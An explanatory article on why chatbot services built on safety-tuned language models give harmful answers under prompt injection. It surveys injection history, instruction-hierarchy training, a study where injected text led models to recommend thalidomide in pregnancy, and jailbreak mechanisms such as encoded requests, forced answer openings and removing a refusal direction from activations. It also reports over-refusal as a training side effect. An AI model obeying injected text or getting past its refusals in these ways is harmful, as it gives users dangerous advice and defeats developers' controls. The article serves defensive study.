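# Why services built on safety-tuned language models answer harmful requests when instructions are injected

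## How a wrapped service handles a request

Many of the chatbots on company websites are wrapped services: applications that send their users' messages to a large language model and add their own instructions, data and checks. The company that builds the application is the developer. The model it uses, called the underlying model, usually comes from another company, the provider, which trains and hosts it and sells access to it. Providers put their models through safety tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model to decline requests for harmful information. A developer might reasonably expect the model to refuse these requests on a shop's help page as it does in the provider's own chat window.

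Services sometimes answer harmful requests because of prompt injection, in which someone inserts text into the service's input and the model treats it as a command, although the developer never authorised it. Many injections only embarrass the company, but others make the service give out information that its underlying model would have declined to give if asked directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the risk list that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published in August 2026. It also reports that recorded incidents remain fairly few.

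### One message, from keyboard to screen

For example, a customer might ask the help chatbot on a garden shop's website which slug killer she can use if she has a dog.

Her message first goes through an input filter. A filter is a separate check on what enters or leaves the model (vendors often say "guardrail"), and it may be anything from a list of forbidden phrases to a small classifier that flags known attacks. The security consultancy WithSecure (2024) also suggests an allow-list of permitted topics at this stage. The input filter checks only what the user wrote, perhaps with earlier turns of the conversation, because the shop's software has not fetched any documents yet. A filter that runs only here will therefore miss a command in a document. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) noted in *Not what you've signed up for* that some systems of the time did not apply their input filters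 to fetched text.

Next the shop's software builds the assembled prompt, which is everything the model receives for one answer. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this step formally, also using a shopping chatbot as its running example. The user's message is $P_U$. The application picks out the product, $f(P_U)$, here "slug killer", and looks it up in its own sources to get $g(f(P_U))$, a step called retrieval. Then it combines the message with what it found into the prompt $P_A = \alpha(P_U, g(f(P_U)))$. The developer wrote the function $\alpha$, but other people wrote much of the text it combines.

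| Part of the assembled prompt | In the garden shop | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions: be polite, keep to gardening, recommend what is in stock | Developer |
| History | Earlier questions and answers | User and model |
| Retrieved text | Catalogue entries, manufacturers' leaflets, customer reviews | Developer and third parties |
| Tool results | Stock levels, a courier's delivery note | Developer's systems and third parties |
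| User's message | The question about slug killer | User |

A check at this point could inspect the whole prompt. But the prompt contains many legitimate commands from the developer, so the check would also need information about who wrote each line.

The assembled prompt now goes to the provider, who controls the model and its training but did not write any of this text. Jiang and colleagues point out that the provider receives only $P_A$. The customer's original message stays with the shop, so the provider cannot tell whether someone altered the request on the way. Any moderation the provider runs at this stage has the same limitation.

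The model returns a raw answer, $R_L$, and an output filter checks it before it reaches the customer. WithSecure lists toxic, biased and harmful text among the things to look for at this stage. Everyone who contributed to the prompt had some influence on the answer. From the answer alone, the filter can detect that the text explains something dangerous, but not whether the customer wanted that explanation or the request came from a planted review.

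After any trimming and formatting, the application shows the customer its final version, $R_A$. She never sees $R_L$, so she cannot separate the model's words from the application's. If she gets an apology, neither she nor a researcher testing the shop from outside knows which part of the service produced it.

### A refusal is a learned response

That apology may be a refusal, meaning that the model itself declined. How dependable a refusal is depends on how the model produces it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), bases its whole argument on the fact that the model does only this and has no separate channel for rules.

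Safety tuning changes the model's predictions. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For harmful requests, they prefer a polite refusal. After enough examples, a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of a harmful request, even one that was not among the examples.

The model's refusal depends on the entire prompt, so a change in the surrounding text can change the answer even when the request stays the same. A lock on the shop's chemicals cabinet, by contrast, stays shut whatever the visitor says about himself. SecurityBrief UK draws the same contrast between patterns learned from training data and strict enforcement of rules in its report on the NCSC's guidance. Learned refusals can still be strong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was harder to talk out of its refusals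 than earlier models, but Greshake and colleagues, who cite that report, found that it was still possible.

Suppose another visitor asks the garden chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog with something from the shop. The underlying model may refuse, or a filter may block the exchange. We learn much less about the model from a block, because an input filter stops the message before the model receives it, and an output filter may have stopped an answer in which the model complied in full.

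The visitor may also get the chatbot to do something unrelated and harmless, such as writing a football song. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison (2022) passed on a user's report that people could lead a Google demonstration onto other subjects, though it was supposed to talk only about dogs. The shop might object to paying for football songs, but only the developer's instruction to keep to gardening has failed. The song did not test the provider's safety tuning, since no one trained the model to refuse songs, so it does not show that the chatbot would answer the poisoning question.

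The remaining possibility, and the failure that needs explaining, is harmful compliance, in which the service supplies the harmful information or advice requested, whether the request came from the user or from an injected instruction. The number of successful diversions is a poor measure of harmful compliance, because a service can be very easy to divert and still rarely give harmful answers.

### Injection and its early history

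In direct injection, the user types the injected instructions. In indirect injection, the instructions are in other content the model reads, such as a review on the shop's product page, and the customer whose question fetches that review may not know it contains a command. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application. He blames the way developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then trust the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Some cases share features of both kinds of injection. Greshake and colleagues mention people who copy text from a website into a chatbot, unaware that the site's owner has added a command to it, so the user enters an injection that a third party wrote.

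On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether "services that wrap GPT-3" were open to something like SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Willison, who used the term "prompt injection" four months later, has since credited that message with coining it. Jonathan Cefalu of the start-up Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI, also in May 2022.

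The problem gained public attention in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a passage but instead followed an order inside the passage to output a silly phrase. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem and explained that it mattered outside demonstrations because developers were building products on GPT-3 by concatenating strings. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. Users got it to repeat nonsense and disclose its standing instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. By 16 September, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, had admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable solution to prompt injection.

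Researchers at first sorted prompt injection attacks by what they did to the developer's prompt. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which describes work on models from 2022, uses two categories from Perez and Ribeiro: goal hijacking, which makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of following the prompt, and prompt leaking, which makes it print the prompt. Neither requires the model to produce dangerous content. The paper also notes that training on human feedback was already used to reduce harmful output, but that nobody had yet applied it to injection.

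In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on their own test applications. Attackers had usually been users manipulating their own sessions, but indirect injection let a stranger influence other people's sessions by planting text where a service was likely to retrieve it. In Bing's browser sidebar, web page text invisible to the reader could affect the model. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

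### A dispute over terms

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The term spread shortly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, among people typing directly into the provider's own product. The standard references disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection or something separate.

Willison (2024) wants to keep the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" separate. By his definitions, reproduced in the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection attacks an application by exploiting how it combines the developer's trusted text with untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety measures inside the model. An attack is therefore not prompt injection unless the application combines the two kinds of text. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had long counted jailbreaking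 as a subset of prompt injection but changed his view after an exchange on X. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) also separates the terms, saying that a jailbreak makes a malicious request look benign and an injection makes user input look like an instruction from the system.

OWASP, by contrast, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The 2023 edition of its list, OWASP (2023), described direct injection as "jailbreaking" the system prompt. The NCSC has also used "prompt injection" broadly, for any user input that makes a model behave in an unintended way, including producing offensive output, which is much wider than David C's definition. Pillar Security, a vendor, says that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, follows the same classification as OWASP. Pillar accepts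 that there is some logic to the grouping, since both attacks use crafted input, but complains that buyers of "prompt injection protection" cannot tell which of the two they are paying for protection against.

The narrow definitions are more useful here because they separate problems that different companies have to address. OWASP tells developers that safeguards in the system prompt and in input handling can reduce injection, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training. Much of the disagreement over the terms also disappears if "injection" means a route into the prompt and "jailbreak" means an intended effect on the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) arranges its taxonomy of attacks partly by the attacker's goals. In Cisco's account of that taxonomy, producing harmful output is a goal, while direct and indirect injection are techniques.

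Injections and jailbreaks can occur separately. If a planted review makes the garden chatbot praise one brand of compost, that is an injection but not a jailbreak. Coaxing a forbidden answer out of a bare model, with no developer's text in the prompt, is only a jailbreak. Both occur together when text that entered through the service stops the model from refusing. The injected words change the context in which the model reads the request, so the request no longer resembles the ones it learned to decline. The shop cannot retrain the model, and the provider cannot see how the text got in.

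Jiang and colleagues measured something close to this with an online shop's chatbot running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The customers only wanted help choosing between two products, such as a pear and a banana. Without an attack, neither model gave a toxic answer. The researchers then poisoned the shop's database in two ways and judged the answers themselves. They found toxic content in 78 and 84 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers under the two methods, and in 88 and 100 per cent of GPT-4's.

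Both models are long out of date, and insults in a shopping chat are far less harmful than instructions for a poisoning. The attacker also controlled the shop's data, which the author of a single review cannot do. Even so, the user had not asked for anything objectionable, and text from a third party was enough to make the models produce content that the provider's restrictions were supposed to prevent. The newer and more capable model complied more often, perhaps because it was better at following instructions, regardless of who wrote them.

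## How injected instructions compete with the developer's

The shop chatbot's insults came from sentences in a database that the model treated as instructions. Database engines once had a similar weakness, which engineers removed with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, so the engine can never run the input as an instruction, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains. Processors can likewise mark a region of memory as not executable. A language model offers the garden shop's developer no equivalent protection, as the NCSC warned.

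### One sequence of tokens

Software turns the assembled prompt into one sequence of tokens before the model processes it. Special tokens called role markers show where the system prompt ends and where the customer's message or a tool result begins. The model processes these markers in the same way as the words around them. *ASIDE* (2025) notes that an ordinary model gives a word the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. The model has to learn what a marker means for the words that follow it.

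*When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two sources of that learning. Providers deliberately train models to prefer text under the more privileged labels. Ordinary training data teach the same preference, because they now include many chat logs and records of automated tasks in which the assistant nearly always does what the system prompt says. Text mislabelled as more privileged therefore gains influence. If a developer pastes a customer's words into the system prompt, the model gives them the same weight as the developer's own.

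The line between instruction and data is often unclear, which makes it hard to train models never to follow anything in retrieved text. A manufacturer's leaflet is full of instructions (wear gloves, keep pets off the treated bed) that the chatbot should pass on to the customer. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain information in one context but, with the same wording, implies an order to share project details in another.

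Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure of how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat the model as a function $g$ with one input for instructions and one for data. Each test case has a task $s$, some data $d$ and a probe $x$, which is a short extra request. The separation score compares the model's answers when the probe is in the data with its answers when the probe is in the instructions:

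$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of test cases and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero because it would receive the same text both times.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a commercial model, so Zverev and colleagues check the answer for a word that shows the model has followed the probe. In one case, the model is told to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a probe asking for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as text to be judged. The practical score is based on the cases in which the word appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the share of those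 cases in which the word disappears when the probe is moved to the data. Across 9,160 cases, no model they tested separated instructions from data well. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The models are old now, but the result did not depend on a clever attacker, because the probes were harmless questions with no attempt at persuasion.

*ASIDE* proposes changing the model itself by applying a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, which distinguishes them from instruction tokens at every position. The provider would have to build this in, and the developer would still have to label the data correctly.

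### Training a model to rank its sources

Providers have mostly kept the single sequence and trained the model to prioritize some parts of it over others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described OpenAI's version in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They attributed many attacks to models often giving a developer's text the same priority as a stranger's. They proposed that system messages should take priority over user messages, and user messages over web pages and other tool results.

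A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, and the training examples had to teach this too. Wallace and colleagues had a model write compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, then split each request into pieces and placed them at different levels of the conversation. The correct answer was the one the model would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text, or a refusal if it could not carry on. The researchers treated every instruction inside a web page, or inside the text supplied for a task such as summarising, as a conflict. Off-topic requests also counted as conflicts, so under this scheme the garden chatbot should refuse the request for the football song.

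GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on these examples resisted attacks better than a copy trained without them on all the main tests, by as much as 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30 per cent, although jailbreaks were deliberately left out of the training data. Explaining the ranking in a system message, without the training, worked much less well. However, the trained model wrongly refused more often on two tests, one of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks and the other of innocent questions about the system message.

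It is less clear that the model had learned to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built to Wallace and colleagues' design. They gave it system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence that lifted the restriction. The model correctly refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence came from the user, but it also refused 99.2 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the system prompt, where the developer is entitled to put it. Without the extra training, GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to the source, refusing 100 per cent of the time in the first case and 74 per cent in the second. The training seems to have taught the model to react to a suspicious sentence wherever it appeared, which a test that puts attacks only in the user's message would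 not detect.

Wang and colleagues found other shortcuts in a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training it on harmless examples. Swapping the contents of the system and user messages hardly changed the answers, because the model relied on the type of task. It also gave more weight to whatever was nearest the beginning of the prompt. On one test, placing general remarks before the developer's real instruction cut the model's performance from 100 per cent to below 50. Some developers routinely open their system prompts with such remarks. Training on more varied examples corrected each shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect new ones to appear as long as the markers remain such a weak signal.

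Research from 2026 suggests that larger and newer models still have this problem. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on its role marker. Similarly, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a user's unsafe request can carry more weight inside the model than the system prompt that forbids it.

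Newer training methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. To earn a reward, the model being trained had to work out whether the two prompts conflicted and still help with any part of the request that was compatible with the system prompt.

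OpenAI published its own successor, *IH-Challenge*, in March 2026. In it, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) objected that the 2025 method used fixed attacks, encouraged false refusals and set tasks that were hard for reasons unrelated to ranking. In their deliberately easy exercises, a higher-ranked role sets a rule that a short program can check, for example that the answer must be valid JSON, must include the word "kiwi" or must not reveal a PIN. Another model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a lower-ranked message to get the rule broken. It tests each draft on the model under training and uses the result of the check to revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model under training is rewarded for following the rule, and as it improves, the attacks that get through become harder.

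A model could do well at this by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added exercises in which the request only looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. The average score on tests for false refusals was 0.95 with these exercises and 0.83 without them.

The main results compare GPT-5-Mini before and after the training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
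| Average over 16 tests of resistance to conflicting instructions | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer's instruction against user's | 83% | 95% |
| System instruction against developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Injections in an internal, fixed test set | 44% | 100% |
| Injections and conflicts in CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
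| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The 100 per cent score offers limited reassurance because the attacks in that set do not adapt to the model. The 127 human attackers did adapt, and they still succeeded on more than one task in ten against the retrained model. They made about 52 attempts per task against it, compared with 33 against the original, and shared a bounty that was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. An attacking model that Guo and colleagues trained against the finished version also kept improving. Most of these scores concern PINs, passwords and formatting, so they measure whose instruction the model follows and are weak evidence of whether a wrapped service would comply with harmful requests.

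The rankings have also become longer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool results. Any two levels can conflict, so the model has to handle ten pairs correctly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training fixes the role labels in advance, usually at fewer than five tiers, and that nobody yet knows whether models can generalise to more. The garden shop would benefit from more tiers, because its own catalogue and a stranger's review may well reach the model under the same label.

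### Who may ask for what

Even if the ranking worked perfectly, nothing in the developer's system prompt would forbid telling the garden shop's visitor how to poison a neighbour's dog, because the prompt covers only manners, gardening and stock.

Guo and colleagues' formal rule for resolving conflicts shows the gap. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the responses that satisfy role $i$, starting with the highest-ranked role. Then

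$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty,}\\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each role narrows the set of acceptable responses, and the model ignores a role whose demands would leave nothing in the set. A polite and accurate answer about a product on the shelves satisfies both the developer and the visitor, so it stays in the set. A planted review can also influence the response if no higher-ranked role has excluded what it instructs the model to do. Wallace and colleagues' blunter assumption, that any instruction on a web page is a conflict, would block the review's instruction but not the visitor's.

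Only a rule about content can exclude the poisoning answer regardless of who asks for it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) accordingly treats a jailbreak as a failure to rank instructions correctly only if the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. In Guo and colleagues' most striking safety result, unsafe answers fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, but the system prompt contained a written safety policy that the harmful requests conflicted with. A developer who leaves out such a policy may not get the same improvement.

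A permissive system prompt creates a different problem, which better ranking of sources would not fix. A medical supplier's prompt might tell the model that all its users are nurses and need exact dosage limits. A member of the public who finds the page may then get figures that the model would otherwise have handled more carefully. The model has ranked its sources correctly, and better ranking would only make it follow the supplier's mistaken assumption more faithfully.

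Providers limit what developers can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. In the company's examples, the safety boundary should prevail when a user wants help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted should generally override a lower-ranking policy against abuse. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarised the order of authority in an early-2025 version, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. In that version, sexual content involving minors was the only content in the strictest category, and models could not even transform such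 material when a user supplied it. Information hazards and sensitive personal data were in a restricted category that allowed transformations.

By these rules, the insults that Jiang and colleagues got out of their shopping chatbot would have been acceptable if the customer had wanted them. They were wrong because the request came from text planted in a database. Instructions for a bomb would be wrong no matter who asked. In theory, then, an injection that passes for the developer's text should permit only what the developer could have permitted.

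The hard rules also depend on training, and trained refusals can fail on unfamiliar inputs regardless of how instructions are ranked. OpenAI writes in the *Model Spec* that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk, and lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the things that can mislead an assistant.

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, tried to build the two kinds of rule into one model. Before answering, their model writes a short chain of reasoning that checks the request against a fixed global policy, which covers critical risks such as child safety and violent extremism. If the model finds such a risk, it refuses or steers the user towards something constructive, without consulting the service's own policy. Otherwise it moves on to that policy, which the service can configure to make the model comply with some categories of risky request.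 This would let a medical chatbot discuss pharmacology and still refuse to help make weapons.

Si and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way, and its average safety score on public test sets rose from 0.708 to 0.959, based on a majority vote of three automated judges. They describe the global policy as non-overridable, but at that score about one answer in 25 is still unsafe. The order of the checks is sensible, but the model does not carry them out as reliably as ordinary program code would.

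### False evidence in a patient's chat

Neither kind of rule helps much when the injected text looks like useful information and arrives in the user's own message. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Their simulated patients wanted ordinary advice about complaints such as a cough or nausea in pregnancy. A third party altered their messages, so the patients were the victims and had no reason to suspect anything.

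The main experiment used 12 scenarios and three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All three are general-purpose products, although Lee and colleagues call them medical models. Each conversation had six turns. In the third, the patient asked about treatment, and a program added text to the message before the model received it. In some scenarios, the added text used the patient's details to make an unsuitable product seem reasonable. In the more dangerous scenarios, it supplied invented research or guidelines. Each model went through each scenario three times with the injection and three times without, for a total of 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

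At the fourth turn, the models gave unsafe or contraindicated advice in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues and four of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each did so in all 36 of their injected dialogues. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30, and refused every time to recommend thalidomide, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient. In 75 of the injected dialogues, the models still gave the bad advice at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

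Ranking instructions by source would have given the injected text the patient's authority, because it appeared under her label. A rule based on content might also have missed the request, since medical assistants are meant to recommend treatments. Much of the injected text also served as evidence. The model is supposed to consider guidelines and studies in its prompt, but Lee and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably distinguish genuine evidence from well-formatted fabrications.

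A smaller test in October 2025 used only the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of the time. The added text came before the patient's first message, as if malicious code in her browser had put it there. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five runs out of five, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. None of the 15 control runs produced the recommendation. These results show that the stronger models could fail badly, but there were too few runs to establish how often, since five successful injections in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about a half. The injection also differed from the one in the main experiment, so the two sets of results do not show whether larger models are safer than small ones.

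Some of the paper's figures do not add up. With three models and three runs each, every scenario should contribute nine injected dialogues, but the totals by level of harm do not match the list of scenarios:

| Level of harm | Scenarios listed | Dialogues expected | Unsafe advice, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 |

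The last two totals look swapped. If they are, the success rate for extremely harmful advice is 93.3 per cent, not the 91.7 per cent in the abstract. Lee and colleagues may instead have counted one scenario at a different level. Their breakdown by subject seems to contain a similar discrepancy, with a case listed under pregnancy counted under ginseng. The control figures are also inconsistent, with four unsafe answers overall but only one in the breakdown by subject. None of this undermines the main finding, because the gap between injected and control dialogues is so large.

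Lee and colleagues tested no service-level filter, which is the bigger limitation for anyone running a wrapped service. They suspect that some keyword filtering made Claude 3 Haiku resistant, but their experiment could not confirm this. They recommend input validation, output monitoring and checks by more than one model. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose similar defenses for hospitals, along with user authentication and a clinician's approval for high-impact actions such as changing a medical record. That paper is a viewpoint article and does not test these defenses either.

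Lee and colleagues doubt that filtering the finished advice would be enough, because an injected recommendation can look like a normal one. This argument is convincing for ginseng or a painkiller but less so for thalidomide, because a simple check against a list of drugs unsafe in pregnancy could catch that recommendation without detecting the injection.

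## Why a trained refusal can fail to appear

Nobody can write a list, like the one of drugs unsafe in pregnancy, for every dangerous question a visitor might ask. When no list covers a question, the service relies on the underlying model to refuse, and researchers have several explanations for why it sometimes doesn't.

### Competing aims and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still start from. One is that providers train a model for several aims at once: to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer, chosen so that the model can hardly follow them and still refuse. Training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends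 to obey. Once it has begun a helpful answer, it continues, because an abrupt refusal would be unlike most of the text it learned from.

Wei and colleagues checked this with controls. One attack added rules that discouraged the usual phrasing of a refusal, and GPT-4 then complied with 25 per cent of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed the rules, it complied with none. Another attack dictated how the answer should begin and succeeded 22 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. The first comparison is more convincing than the second, which is seven requests against two and so is weak evidence on its own.

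Another explanation is that safety tuning covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model learns from an enormous variety of text before it is taught to refuse, and the examples of refusals are much less varied. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form that it was not trained to refuse.

The best evidence for this came from requests and answers written in a standard computer encoding instead of ordinary text. GPT-4 complied with 34 per cent of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3 per cent, mainly because it could not decode the requests, and 91 per cent of its responses were too confused or off-topic to classify.

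Without an attack, GPT-4 complied with one of the 32 requests and Claude with none. For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each model. On a separate set of 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 96 per cent with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude. Wei and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic response as a success without checking its accuracy, so some of these answers may have been useless to a wrongdoer.

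Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between aims is part of what the training optimises and a more capable model acquires new skills that the safety examples may not cover.

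They could not inspect the training data or internals of GPT-4 and Claude, so they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes of these failures were not sufficiently understood.

In a service built on a language model, a planted review that contains instructions on how to write answers could create the same conflict, unless the model has learned to rank its sources reliably.

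### The first few words

Wei and colleagues had noticed that a model is unlikely to refuse once its answer has opened helpfully. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is a general weakness of safety tuning, which they called shallow because it changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its answer.

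Refusals are repetitive. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with one of two stock phrases 96.1 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues then tested the version of Llama-2 without safety tuning, which gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When they started its answers with a refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. Even an untuned model usually continues a refusal once it has begun, because texts that open with a refusal normally continue that way. Safety tuning can therefore appear successful even if it teaches the model little more than to open with a refusal.

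To see whether real tuning had taken this shortcut, they compared the tuned and untuned models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ shows why that matters:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Tuning can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If anything else then produces that first token, the second factor is as large as it was before tuning.

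Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start explaining something dangerous and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practice recovering from.

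Qi and colleagues tested the idea by making the tuning deeper. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal after a random number of tokens, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these along with ordinary harmless requests.

| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
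| Text found by automated search added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful, with its win rate on a general test falling from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The first two rows show a near-complete repair, as expected when the training examples closely resemble the test. Automated search still succeeded nearly one time in five, so shallow tuning probably explains only part of its success.

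### Refusal inside the model

A different group of researchers looked for refusal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

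$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} \mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} \mathbf{x}(t)$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the list of activations at a chosen layer, read at one of the special tokens that follow the instruction $t$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is a direction in the space of possible activations. When Arditi and colleagues added this direction while a model processed harmless requests, the model began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

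A visitor to the garden shop cannot do this, because it requires access to the model's internals. But Arditi and colleagues also found that text alone had a similar effect in one case. They added a single string, found by automated search, to 128 harmful requests to a small Qwen model. Activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests, whereas random text of the same length left it high. The parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added string. This is perhaps the most concrete account available of how surrounding text can prevent a refusal, though it comes from one model and one string.

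Some results in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" suggest that refusal does not depend only on that direction in the model's internal activations. After the direction was permanently removed from Llama-2 70B, the model complied with 62.9 per cent of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4 per cent when it had its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, complied with 74.8 per cent without the prompt and 79.2 per cent with it. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

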